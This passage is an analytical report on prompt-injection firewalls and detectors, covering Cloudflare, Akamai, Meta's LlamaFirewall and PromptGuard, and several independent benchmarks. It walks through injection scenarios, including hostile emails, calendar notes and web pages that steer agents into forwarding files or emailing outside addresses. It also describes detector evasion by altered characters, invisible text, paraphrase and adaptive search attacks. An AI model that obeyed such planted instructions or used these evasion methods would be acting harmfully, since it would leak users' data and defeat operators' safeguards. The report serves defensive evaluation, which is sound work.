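| Tool output | No separate check | No separate check described |
| Answer | A separate WAF feature can log sensitive data | Yes, for harmful content and data leaks |

In analyst Rik Turner's terms, Cloudflare's product is mainly a prompt firewall, while Akamai sells both prompt and response firewalls. Neither company describes a retrieval firewall. Akamai's API might let a developer submit an email for inspection before the model reads it, but the developer would have to build that step into the assistant.

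Using both products at the network edge would check the employee's harmless request twice but still leave the supplier's email unchecked. Akamai's response filter would check the summary only after the contract had been sent.

### The vendors' case

A central firewall can help large companies, which often don't know where their developers have added language models. Cloudflare's search can find at least some of these applications, and its dashboard can mark LLM endpoints that appear to lack authentication, which may be a more urgent problem than prompt injection.

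Radwan and Deschamps argue that safeguards built into models differ between providers, whereas a firewall can apply the same policy to all of them. A company can switch models without rewriting its rules, and can add a rule for a newly discovered attack without waiting for every development team to change its code. Cloudflare quotes Rick Radinger of Newfold Digital, a web hosting company, as saying that most of its teams are adding their own AI safeguards but that gaps are inevitable. He looks forward to using the firewall as a "fail-safe", a more modest role than a complete defence.

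In log mode, the firewall encrypts and stores the full text of any request that a detector flags. Security staff can then read the prompt beside the detector's result, which can help with both investigation and tuning. In normal operation, the firewall records only information about the request. Cloudflare also argues that it can recognise an attacker more reliably than a standalone product can, because its network may already have recorded the same address probing a login page.

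These arguments are strongest for public chatbots, where the attacker has to send prompts through the firewall. There the firewall can stop crude attacks, slow down repeated attempts and give the chatbot's operator a record of them. Learning about new attacks from Cloudflare's network, which carries roughly 20% of web traffic, could also become a real advantage, but Cloudflare says it is still exploring ways to do this.

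### Missing error rates

Many other companies sell similar products. TechTarget lists established security companies such as Palo Alto Networks and Check Point, specialists such as Lakera and HiddenLayer, and the large cloud providers Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Forecasts of the market's growth differ as much as estimates of its size. The research firm IT-Harvest expects the market to double in 2026, while 360iResearch's figures imply growth of about 17% a year until 2032.

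Christopher Rodriguez of the research firm IDC told TechTarget that buyers should pay particular attention to accuracy and delay. Buyers have little data for comparing accuracy. Cloudflare's documentation of its injection score contains no detection rate, false positive rate or test set. Cloudflare describes one threshold there as having a "higher false positive rate" than another, but gives no figure for either. It also calls the score a likelihood without stating what share of prompts at a given score are attacks. Akamai claims on its product page that its firewall "detects and blocks" prompt injection, but gives no error rates there either.

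The missing figures matter because attacks are usually a small share of traffic. Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 prompts a day, of which 100 are injections. A detector that catches 90% of the injections and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless prompts would block 90 attacks and 999 legitimate requests. About 8% of the blocked prompts would be attacks. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the share would be about 47%. A buyer cannot tell from the vendors' descriptions which case is closer to reality.

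Neither company's product page cites an independent test of its injection detector. Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps* cites a Forrester ranking of WAFs from the first quarter of 2025, when the public test version of the AI firewall did not yet detect prompt injection. It also cites a Gartner ranking of platforms for building cloud applications, which are a different kind of product. The academic tests of Cloudflare in the previous section measured its defences against SQL injection.

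Some competing products have had more public scrutiny. Meta has published measurements of its open-source LlamaFirewall, and researchers have tested attacks against Google's Model Armor. Those results don't show how well Cloudflare's or Akamai's detector works.

Customers can use log mode to see which harmless prompts the detector flags in their own traffic, which is more useful than a vendor's average error rate. Log mode is much less useful for finding missed attacks, because it stores only prompts that a detector has already flagged. Cloudflare advises customers to raise the threshold if they find attacks getting through, but they need another way to find those attacks. One way is to send the assistant test attacks, including some in emails and documents as well as in the user's prompt, and revise the ones that fail.

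## An open-source LLM firewall: Meta's LlamaFirewall

Meta released LlamaFirewall, a free, open-source LLM firewall, in April 2025. Unlike Cloudflare and Akamai, Meta has published error rates for its firewall. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the firewall works and reports tests of its parts. Meta runs the firewall in production and calls it a final layer of defence.

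Developers build LlamaFirewall into the agent's own program, so it can check text that the agent's tools return, which a filter at the network edge cannot. In the email assistant, LlamaFirewall could check the supplier's message before the model read the hostile line.

### Three scanners

| Scanner | What it examines | Method | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | User prompts and tool output | A small text classifier | Explicit attempts to override the model's instructions |
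| AlignmentCheck (experimental) | The agent's reasoning and actions | A large language model | Actions that do not serve the user's request |
| CodeShield | Code that the agent writes | Pattern rules and analysis of the code's structure | Known types of security flaw |

Chennabasappa and colleagues give the example of an AI travel agent that reads a review site where an attacker has hidden an instruction to send the user's chat history to the attacker's server. PromptGuard scans the page first, and if it detects the instruction, the firewall drops the page. If PromptGuard misses it, the agent may start to summarise the chat history. AlignmentCheck compares that step with the user's request for a beach holiday and can halt the agent before it sends anything.

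For each check, AlignmentCheck gives a language model the user's request, a record of the agent's earlier steps and the latest action. It instructs the model to flag the action only if it is clearly unrelated to the request, and to let doubtful cases pass. In the inbox example, AlignmentCheck has a good chance of stopping the assistant from forwarding the contract, however politely the supplier's email is worded, because forwarding a contract has nothing to do with writing a summary. It is less likely to stop the forwarding if the user asked the assistant to deal with whatever was in the inbox. It is even less likely to stop the payment in Ma and colleagues' bill-payment case, because the user did ask for a payment and only the account number was wrong.

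AlignmentCheck does not read tool output directly, because an injection there could hijack the auditing model as well as the agent. The agent may still repeat the attacker's text in its reasoning, so Meta suggests scanning that reasoning with PromptGuard before AlignmentCheck reads it. AlignmentCheck is also slower than PromptGuard 2. In one published example, two checks took 0.9 and 1.5 seconds, while PromptGuard 2 takes about 0.09 seconds to scan 512 tokens.

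CodeShield checks the code an agent writes for security flaws, which can appear even without an attack. For example, a coding agent may copy a database query that is open to SQL injection from a popular web page. CodeShield can reject that code and make the agent try again. On hand-checked code samples, 96% of those it flagged were insecure, and it found 79% of the insecure ones. It doesn't stop the attack in the supplier's email, because that attack leads the assistant to forward a file, not to write code.

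### How a detector learns, and what its score means

PromptGuard 2 comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Both are tiny compared with current language models. Meta started with DeBERTa, a model already trained on ordinary text, and trained it further on examples labelled as attacks or harmless.

For each example, the classifier produces a score between 0 and 1, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to bring the score closer to the label. The classifier learns whatever features separate the two groups in the training data, without anyone writing rules for what an attack looks like. Some of those features may have little to do with attacks.

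The operator then chooses a threshold, and the firewall blocks any text that scores above it. (Here a high score means a likely attack, the reverse of Cloudflare's scale.) Suppose a crude order to ignore all instructions scores 0.98, a security newsletter that quotes such an order scores 0.60, and the supplier's polite request scores 0.30. A threshold of 0.50 blocks the crude order and the newsletter but misses the supplier's request. Raising the threshold to 0.70 allows the newsletter, and lowering it to 0.25 blocks the supplier's request. No threshold can do both, because the harmless newsletter scores higher than the supplier's request.

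On Meta's private test in English, with thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, the first PromptGuard detected 21.2% of attacks, the larger PromptGuard 2 detected 97.5%, and the smaller PromptGuard 2 detected 88.7%. The first PromptGuard still had a slightly higher AUC than the larger PromptGuard 2, at 0.987 compared with 0.98. Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. AUC takes every possible threshold into account, including many that no operator would use.

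Meta credits the improvement partly to more varied training data and to a change in the training method that reduces false positives on unfamiliar text. PromptGuard 2 also has an easier task than the first version, which tried to detect any attempt to change an agent's goal. That caused too many false positives, because a classifier cannot judge this without knowing what the user wanted. PromptGuard 2 looks only for explicit techniques, such as ordering the model to disregard its instructions or imitating the formatting of a system message. Meta calls these techniques jailbreaks even when a third party hides them in a web page.

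The supplier's polite request uses none of these techniques, so the 97.5% figure is weak evidence of how often PromptGuard 2 would catch it. Meta leaves such cases to AlignmentCheck.

### Meta's results for the combination

Chennabasappa and colleagues tested the two injection scanners on AgentDojo by running them over published records of ten language models working through its 97 tasks. They counted an attack as stopped if either scanner flagged it at any point. If a scanner flagged a successful run that contained no attack, they counted the task as failed.

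| Configuration | Attack success rate | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| No firewall | 17.63% | 47.73% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.53% | 47.01% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.89% | 43.09% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.68% |

These figures support stacking defences, at least when the two examine different things. Adding AlignmentCheck to PromptGuard stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that still succeeded against PromptGuard alone. Adding PromptGuard to AlignmentCheck stopped about 40% of the attacks that still succeeded against AlignmentCheck alone, and reduced utility very little. The attack success rate with both scanners is a little above the 1.2% expected if their misses were unrelated. With both in place, the agents completed about a tenth fewer tasks than they did with neither.

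But every attack in this test used the same style of injection, and Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge that PromptGuard alone may not be enough against more varied attacks. The test was also static. They scanned old records, so the results don't show what an agent would do after the firewall removed a page it needed.

In a second test, Meta ran AlignmentCheck on 600 scenarios it had built itself, half of them attacks. With Llama 4 Maverick, one of Meta's large models, as the auditor, AlignmentCheck detected over 83% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 2.5% of the harmless scenarios. Meta's smallest models raised far more false alarms, so an operator cannot save much money by using a cheap auditor.

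### Altered text and other languages

Trendyol, a large Turkish online retailer, tested LlamaFirewall while considering language models for its developers' tools. According to Cyber Security News' *Meta’s Llama Firewall Bypassed Using Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, half of Trendyol's 100 injection texts got through. The firewall missed an instruction in Turkish, words with some letters changed to digits, and instructions hidden with invisible characters. CodeShield also approved code with an obvious SQL injection flaw. Trendyol reported its first findings to Meta on 5 May 2025. Meta closed the report a month later as "informative" and paid no bounty.

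Trendyol's 50% is not directly comparable with Meta's 97.5%, because Trendyol was looking for weaknesses. Claremont Graduate University's *When the Firewall Fails* (2025) gives the same total as Trendyol, but neither account breaks it down by type of attack or reports false positives. PromptGuard is a trained classifier with no list of keywords, so Cyber Security News cannot be quite right that the firewall relies on English keywords and exact matches. More likely, the training data contained too few examples of these kinds of attack. Meta had tested the larger model on machine translations into eight other languages and reported an AUC of 0.995, but a good average can hide a weakness in one language.

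*Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by researchers at Lancaster University and the security company Mindgard, shows how much such weaknesses differ between products. The researchers tested six detectors, including Meta's first Prompt Guard. They altered 476 injection prompts and 78 jailbreaks in 20 ways. Twelve involved changing characters, such as by substituting lookalike letters. The other eight involved using the detector's responses to find the words that most affected its verdict, then replacing or misspelling them.

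The table shows the share of injection prompts that each detector classed as harmless. For altered prompts, it is the average across the methods.

| Detector | Unaltered | Characters altered | Words altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure Prompt Shield | 41.1% | 72.0% | 62.9% |
| Protect AI v1 | 61.7% | 77.3% | 95.2% |
| Protect AI v2 | 15.9% | 20.3% | 67.9% |
| Meta Prompt Guard (first version) | 0.2% | 70.4% | 2.8% |
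| Vijil Prompt Injection | 0.9% | 88.0% | 14.8% |

The sixth detector, Nvidia's NeMo Guard, looks only for jailbreaks. It missed 13% of them unaltered and 73% after changes to the characters.

Prompt Guard did best on unaltered prompts and on prompts with changed words, but most attacks got past it when their characters were changed. Protect AI v2 was better against changed characters and weaker against changed words. An operator could reasonably want both, since each would catch attacks that the other missed. But one method of hiding text in invisible characters got every prompt past every detector.

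In this study, success means only that the detector called a prompt harmless. Hackett and colleagues did check whether altered prompts still worked, but say this needs more rigorous measurement. In one example, changing a word turns a request for "sensitive" patient information into one for "specific" information, which may be useless to the attacker.

They also used Protect AI v2, a detector anyone can download, to prepare attacks on Microsoft's service, which returns only a verdict. This helped seven of the eight word-changing methods, although the best success rate rose only from 70.0% to 73.1%. LlamaFirewall is free to download too, so an attacker can practise on a private copy. Publishing it openly also helps defenders, because independent researchers can measure the detector's errors.

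Some of these evasions are fairly simple to fix. Claremont Graduate University recommends stripping invisible characters before the scan, and software can also convert many lookalike letters to ordinary ones. Neither step helps against paraphrase or an unfamiliar language.

Cisco's *Bypassing Meta's Llama Classifier* describes how attackers could get past the first Prompt Guard by splitting words into single characters. Meta changed how PromptGuard 2 divides text into tokens to resist inserted spaces and broken words, but text in which Trendyol replaced letters with digits still got past it.

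### Independent comparisons from 2026

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested Protect AI v2 and both sizes of PromptGuard 2. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in one dataset, then kept that threshold for other kinds of text, as an operator might after an initial trial.

| | PromptGuard 2, 86M | PromptGuard 2, 22M | Protect AI v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed: jailbreak prompts | 1.0% | 8.3% | 13.6% |
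| Missed: direct injections | 53.2% | 83.7% | 54.8% |
| Missed: scams and misinformation in documents | 21.7% | 90.0% | 65.0% |
| Missed: harmless-sounding instructions in documents | 69.3% | 96.7% | 69.3% |
| Wrongly flagged: ordinary documents | 14.5% | 2.7% | 39.7% |
| Wrongly flagged: prompts with words typical of attacks | 19.2% | 13.0% | 46.0% |

The first row is consistent with Meta's claim that PromptGuard 2 is good at detecting jailbreaks. The 150 attacks in the fourth row are the most similar to the supplier's email. They told the model to change its behaviour, for example to translate its answer, without asking for anything that sounded harmful. The larger PromptGuard 2 missed more than two-thirds of them. Its false positive rate also rose from 1% on the original prompts to 14.5% on emails and tables, so a threshold chosen on one kind of text may be badly wrong for another.

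The document attacks that PromptGuard 2 missed had an average score of about 0.002, far below borderline. Staff who reviewed only borderline scores would never see these attacks.

Biswas found one cause by scoring the same harmless-sounding instructions alone and inside documents. Protect AI v2's average score was 0.523 for the instructions alone and 0.070 inside documents. The score stayed high when the surrounding text was meaningless padding of the same length, so the drop came from the ordinary prose rather than the added length. PromptGuard 2 scored the instructions near zero in both cases. Biswas also used software to rewrite attacks as innocuous prose, and the detectors missed nearly all of the rewritten attacks.

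Some of the missed attacks worked. About 41% of the document injections succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with no other defence, and the larger version of PromptGuard 2 missed 60% of the successful ones. A stronger model would probably resist more of the injections.

PromptGuard 2's detection rate was similarly low in a broader comparison, *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026). *PIDS-Bench* tested it on English prompts from six categories of injection, including false context and attempts to extract data. It detected 36.9% of the attacks, and 32.4% of attacks with altered characters. The small gap suggests that Meta's repair may have helped, although the two sets contained different prompts. PromptGuard 2 also wrongly flagged 15.2% of harmless prompts chosen because they resembled attacks. Protect AI's detector caught 85.8% of attacks but wrongly flagged 21.6% of those harmless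 prompts.

Meta's 97.5% and Shire and Kim's 36.9% can both be correct, because Meta counted explicit jailbreak techniques while Shire and Kim counted many other things an attacker might write. To interpret a vendor's detection rate, a buyer needs to know which attacks the vendor counted.

A detector's score also depends on where the test data comes from. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained detectors on 18 datasets and measured an AUC of 0.996 when the test texts came from the same datasets. When Fomin held back each dataset in turn and tested on that one, the AUC fell to 0.912. A detector can learn, for example, that anything formatted like one collection of office emails is harmless. This raises its test score but doesn't help it catch an attack sent as an office email. Fomin works for Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents.

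Adjusting the threshold does not always help. Shire and Kim trained three detectors and tried every threshold, but no detector combined strong overall accuracy with a false positive rate of 10% or less on security-related prompts from public collections. Their best detector scored about a third of the difficult harmless prompts above 0.9 and most of the rest below 0.1. The high-scoring harmless prompts were mixed in with the attacks, so no reasonable threshold could separate them. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports an extreme case on a test that mixed attacks with similar harmless prompts. The detector in LLM Guard, another LLM firewall, caught no attacks when its threshold was set for 1% false positives.

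### When one message in 10,000 is an attack

In the previous section's chatbot example, one prompt in 1,000 was an attack and most alerts were false. Alerts are even less reliable when attacks are rarer. Suppose an assistant reads 1,000,000 messages, 100 of which are attacks, and its detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages.

It catches 95 attacks and misses five. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless messages, which is 9,999 false alarms. Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts, or about 0.94%, are real.

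The general formula, where *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false positive rate and *p* the share of messages that are attacks, is:

share of alerts that are real = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Even if the detector caught all 100 attacks, still under 1% of its 10,099 alerts would be real. For half of the alerts to be real, it could wrongly flag only 95 of the 999,900 harmless messages, or about one in 10,500. Meta reports PromptGuard 2's results at a false-alarm rate roughly a hundred times higher. If the mail resembled Biswas's documents, with 14.5% wrongly flagged, there would be about 145,000 false alarms.

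If staff spent two minutes on each of the 10,094 alerts, they would need about 336 hours to find 95 attacks. If the firewall blocked these messages automatically instead, the assistant would lose 9,999 legitimate ones. Employees complain when an invoice is missing from a summary, but an attack that gets through may go unnoticed.

The operator therefore has good reason to loosen the filter by raising its threshold. Suppose this cuts the false positive rate to 0.1% and the detection rate to 70%.

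| | Original threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 95 | 70 |
| Attacks missed | 5 | 30 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | about 1,000 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.9% | 6.5% |

The workload falls by about 90%, but six times as many attacks get through, and more than 90% of alerts are still false. Adding a second detector would not solve this if either one could raise an alert, because the second would add its own false alarms.

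Checking what the assistant does, as AlignmentCheck tries to, can increase the share of alerts that are real, because an assistant usually sends far fewer messages than it reads. Suppose it sends 10,000 messages while reading the million, and 100 of the messages it sends result from attacks. A check with the same error rates would catch 95 of those 100 and raise 99 false alarms, so about half of its alerts would be real.

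## Four detectors against attackers who adapt

Most of the error rates in the previous section come from attacks that nobody revised to get past the detector being tested. *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues published in October 2025, tests 12 defences against attackers who do revise their attacks. Its 14 authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and USENIX Security, a leading academic conference, accepted it for 2026. Four of the 12 defences are detectors: Protect AI's, Meta's PromptGuard 2, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.

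### How the attackers worked

The study assumes an attacker who knows how the defence works, can try many versions of an attack and has plenty of computing power. In the tests on agents, though, the attacker controls only a passage inside a tool's output, much as the supplier in the inbox example controls only an email.

All the attacks follow the same loop. In one of the AgentDojo cases, the user asks an assistant to list the attendees of a calendar event, and the attacker wants the assistant to email an outside address.

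1. Propose. The attacker writes one or more texts to place in the event's description.
2. Score. The assistant runs with each text in place, and the attacker records how close it came to sending the email.
3. Select. The attacker keeps the most promising texts.
4. Update. The attacker uses what it has learned to write new versions, and the loop starts again.

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker, which differ mainly in how they produce new versions.

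| Attacker | How it produces new versions | Defences attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Calculates from the model's internal values which tokens to swap | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning | Trains a language model on the scores of its own attempts | 4 |
| Search | Asks a language model to improve on earlier attempts | 8, including the four detectors |
| People | Rely on their own judgement | The same 8 |

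In the search attack, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro generated eight new texts at a time from a selection of earlier attempts and their results. A second model rated each attempt from 1 to 10 to show which failures came close to succeeding. When a detector was in place, the attacker also received the detector's verdict and confidence score. The search was limited to 800 attempts per case.

### The other eight defences

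Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks untrusted text so the model can recognise it as data, sandwiching repeats the user's request after the tool output, and RPO adds wording that a program has optimised to resist attacks. The search attack succeeded in 99% of cases against spotlighting and 95% against sandwiching when the agent used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Another three defences train the model itself to resist attacks. AgentDojo's fixed attacks reportedly succeeded against one of them, Meta SecAlign, 2% of the time, and the search attack raised that rate to 96%. Against Circuit Breakers, a defence aimed at jailbreaks, the reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded every time. This attacker often beat the trained models by imitating the operator's instructions, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that a passage's style affects a model more than its role tag does.

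The last two detectors rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the tool output and not from the user. On the open model Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker did not know that MELON was there. When the attacker knew how MELON worked, the attack used conditional texts that took effect only during the user's real task, and the success rate rose to 95%. The other defence, Data Sentinel, asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the suspicious text, and treats failure as a sign of injection. The successful attacks redefined the terms of the user's task without interfering with that test.

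### Results for the four detectors

PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector are small classifiers trained on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. Model Armor is a proprietary product. Nasr and colleagues attacked each detector in 80 cases from AgentDojo's Slack, travel and office environments, leaving out the banking cases, which they considered less realistic. The table gives the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model.

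| Detector | Attack success, fixed text | Attack success, search | Median attempts before a success | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |

(The main text puts Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor all above 90%, slightly higher than the table does for two of them.)

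PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but missed many adaptive ones. Ma and colleagues' tests showed the same pattern, with the success rate of attacks against PIGuard rising from 0% to 28%. The rise was larger here, possibly because the attacker was stronger. It had hundreds of attempts and access to PIGuard's confidence scores, while the attacker in Ma and colleagues' tests had six rounds of revision. The agents and cases also differed, so comparing the two rises doesn't isolate the effect of the extra attempts.

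PIGuard did best of the four against the attacks, but with it in place the agent completed only 38 of AgentDojo's 97 legitimate tasks, compared with 72 without it. With PromptGuard, the agent completed only two fewer tasks than with no detector, but PromptGuard stopped very few attacks. Nasr and colleagues doubt whether the detectors that showed some resistance would remain resistant if an operator tuned them to an acceptable false positive rate. PIGuard's lead may therefore come partly from a stricter threshold.

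Protect AI's detector also made 34 tasks fail. It misclassified some of the secrets that the attacker wanted to steal as attacks and removed them. Nasr and colleagues left those cases out of the attack success rate against it, since no attacker could have succeeded.

The PromptGuard result applies to PromptGuard alone, because the study did not test it together with AlignmentCheck, LlamaFirewall's other injection scanner.

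### Why the successful texts looked harmless

Few of the successful texts resembled the crude orders that detectors learn to recognise. One that passed Protect AI's detector presented deleting a file as part of a company's procedure for rescheduling meetings. One that passed PromptGuard described the attendee list as provisional and the full list as available by emailing an automated service. In both cases the attacker's action looked like an ordinary step in the user's task.

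A detector that reads only the calendar entry has little basis for rejecting such a text, because a genuine note can use the same words. Organisers do ask people to email a registration desk, and companies do have odd procedures for logging changes. The genuine note and the attack differ in who wrote the note, who owns the address and what the user wanted, but the detector receives none of this information.

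The operator could lower the threshold until the detector flagged any note that asked for an email, but it would then also flag booking confirmations, requests for missing invoices and most messages from the personnel department. Nasr and colleagues make the same argument, and add that the detectors already raise more false alarms than the other kinds of defence. With Model Armor, for example, the agent failed 15 of the 72 tasks it had completed without it, and 90% of the search attacks still got through.

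A check that also received the user's request would have more evidence, because someone who asks for a list of attendees does not usually expect the assistant to send an email. But a text that claims that sending the email is how to get the list could mislead that check too.

### The contest

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. It had 40 challenges, each with a task from the user and a goal for the attacker. Contestants entered a text, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran, and tried again. They did not know which model they were attacking or that a defence might be in place.

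Contestants beat every challenge. People and the search program both attempted 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every one, while the program succeeded in 69%. The comparison is uneven because it compares hundreds of people with a single run of the program. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

The rates for individual submissions look very different. With PromptGuard in front of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, 23.8% of submissions succeeded, compared with 9.3% without a detector. For the version of that model that reasons before it answers, the rate rose from 12.8% to 32.5% with Protect AI's detector.

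The detectors probably did not help the attackers. The contest awarded $200 for the shortest successful text on each challenge, so people who had found a working text kept submitting shorter versions. Contestants also ranged from experts to beginners, and not everyone tried every challenge. The share of successful submissions is therefore a poor measure of a detector, although it shows that success was often rare. On GPT-5 with Protect AI's detector, the rate rounds to 0.0%, which means fewer than one success in 2,000 submissions.

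The appendix gives such rates for PromptGuard and Protect AI's detector but not for PIGuard or Model Armor. The main text reports hundreds of successful human attacks across the detectors, including 123 "even under the strictest setting".

### Were the attackers too strong?

An outsider attacking a company's assistant would not normally see the detector's confidence score, which an attacker can use to judge which rejected texts came closer to passing. The figures of 71% to 94% are therefore closer to a worst case than to a forecast of what a company would experience.

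But attackers can succeed without the score. The contestants never received it, although they could watch the agent's reasoning, which outsiders usually can't see. Ma and colleagues' attacker learned only how many of its trial runs had worked. Attackers who do want the score can get it privately from PromptGuard and Protect AI's detector, since both are free to download. For a closed product, Mindgard suggests practising on a similar open model, although this helped Hackett and colleagues only slightly against Microsoft's service.

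The objection that these attacks take too much computing power is weaker. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts, and the median successful attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro took between 21 and 46 attempts, depending on the detector. The detectors did make attackers work harder, since the median without one was 13. An employee who received 46 strange emails might notice, but an attacker with a copy of the same assistant can make the first 45 attempts on the copy and send only the last one.

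The choice of model matters more. With GPT-5 Mini as the agent's model, the search succeeded in 75% of cases with no detector, 75% with PromptGuard, 56% with Model Armor and 49% with PIGuard. All the models in the study are now old, and some newer ones resist much better. On Claude Haiku 4.5, Ma and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded in under 2% of cases even without a filter. A company with a recent model should not expect nine attacks in ten to succeed, but it also should not expect the detector to recognise the attacks, since the successful texts in this study looked like ordinary business messages whichever model the agent used.

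The 12 defences cannot be ranked from these results, because the tests and attackers varied between defences and the detectors flagged harmless text at very different rates. The study was designed to find out whether each defence could be broken, which does not require a common scale.

Nasr and colleagues consider detectors easy to deploy and a "useful—but limited" part of a broader defence, with practical value against unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Operators of public chatbots have the most to gain from detectors, because they receive many copied attack texts.

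### The case for adaptive tests

Most of the 12 defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, which usually used fixed lists of attacks. Nasr and colleagues give two reasons why such lists mislead. First, existing lists are short and developers often use similar examples to build the defence, so a good score may only mean that the defence recognises attacks like those it was trained on. Second, real attackers can write attacks that aren't on the list, and will drop any that fail.

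The results for GPT-5 Mini show how little a fixed test can reveal. AgentDojo's standard attack text succeeded 0% of the time with or without a detector, so the test couldn't show whether any detector helped. But the search attack succeeded in 75% of cases against the unprotected model.

Earlier studies had reached similar conclusions. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, had already bypassed eight defences for agents, with attack success rates consistently above 50%. Two of the authors of *The Attacker Moves Second*, Carlini and Tramèr, had also worked on *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), the study that broke 13 defences for image recognition. In an interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, Carlini explains what it means to an attacker that an image classifier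 gets 70% of hostile images right: try four times, and one will probably work. (If the attempts are independent, the chance is 76%.)

The length of the test matters too. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model protected by sandwiching. Over 25 rounds, 0.4% of the attacks leaked something. Over 277 rounds, 3.8% did, and the worst leak went from trivial to almost complete. Tests shorter than 50 to 100 rounds may seriously overrate a defence, according to the paper.

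Adaptive tests have their own weaknesses. A low success rate may only mean that the attacker was not very good, since the contestants succeeded where the search program had failed. An automated attacker can also learn to raise its score without achieving anything. Against StruQ, another of the trained defences, it got a high score by repeating a string many times, which revealed nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore ask developers not to treat their automated attacks as a new pass mark. In their view, no test can prove a defence secure.

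Fixed tests are still useful because they are easy to run and repeat. They give a fair idea of how a filter will handle attackers who copy published texts, but not attackers who write their own.

### The claim about stacking

Nasr and colleagues write that stacking more detectors does not resolve the underlying problem, and that their attacks kept working "even when multiple guardrails are combined". Of the study's claims, this one matters most to a company considering a second LLM firewall, but it has less support than the others. The study evaluated each defence in isolation, and none of its results tables has a row for two detectors in series.

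The appendix does include one kind of combination, a detector in front of a model trained to resist prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues put each detector in front of Llama 3.3 70B and Meta SecAlign, a version of that model with this extra training, and ran the search attack on each pairing.

| Detector | Attack success, Llama 3.3 70B | Attack success, Meta SecAlign | Median attempts, Llama | Median attempts, Meta SecAlign |
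|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96% | 14 | 37 |
| Protect AI | 94% | 94% | 22 | 61 |
| PIGuard | 61% | 64% | 45 | 93 |
| PromptGuard 2 | 99% | 95% | 22 | 53.5 |
| Model Armor | 82% | 82% | 22 | 70 |

The extra training hardly changed how many cases the attacker eventually won, but successful attacks took at least twice as many attempts. Adding PIGuard to the trained model reduced attack success from 96% to 64%, but it also reduced utility from 73% to 38%. These results support the claim that combined defences can still be broken. They don't show that a second defence adds nothing, and they don't measure the effect of adding a second detector.

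Two detectors are likely to miss many of the same attacks. PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector are built the same way, and an attack that reads like an ordinary business note gives all of them little to detect. A program that searches for text that gets past one detector can also include the second detector's verdict in its score. Still, Hackett and colleagues found that altering characters defeated one product and altering words defeated another, so a second detector would probably stop some attacks and delay others.

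Researchers have tested whole stacks of safeguards against jailbreaks. In *STACK*, Gleave and colleagues built a set of filters that reduced the success rate of ordinary attacks to 0% on one collection of dangerous requests, but an attack designed to break the filters in stages succeeded 71% of the time. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small, old open model. Without safeguards, an adaptive attack succeeded in 74% of attempts. One safeguard, a language model trained to judge prompts and answers, reduced this to 3% on its own. Another reduced it to 65%, and the other five made no measurable difference.

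One of the seven layers in that stack did nearly all the blocking. A different attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, got past that layer 19% of the time. The full stack also refused 83% of harmless test prompts, well above the 60% that Alotaibi and Ahmed had estimated from the safeguards' separate results. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites a related, older finding from software engineering. Knight and Leveson showed that separately written versions of the same program could not be assumed to fail independently.

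Some results favour layering. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a 34-detector firewall that caught all 20 texts its developers had adapted to evade individual layers. One detector, which judges meaning, flagged all 20 by itself, while the keyword and text-matching detectors together flagged 14. But nobody had revised the texts to evade the whole firewall, and it caught only 22 of 30 paraphrased injections in long business documents.

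The study of leaked secrets suggests that the kind of defence matters more than the number. Several model-based defences each allowed leaks that scored 0.9 or more for severity. Combined, they still allowed leaks, but the worst in 5,000 attacks scored only 0.10. A fixed filter on the model's output, which did not rely on a model, stopped every leak in 15,000 attacks on its own. Its task was easier than filtering the supplier's email, because the operator knew in advance which secrets the model held.

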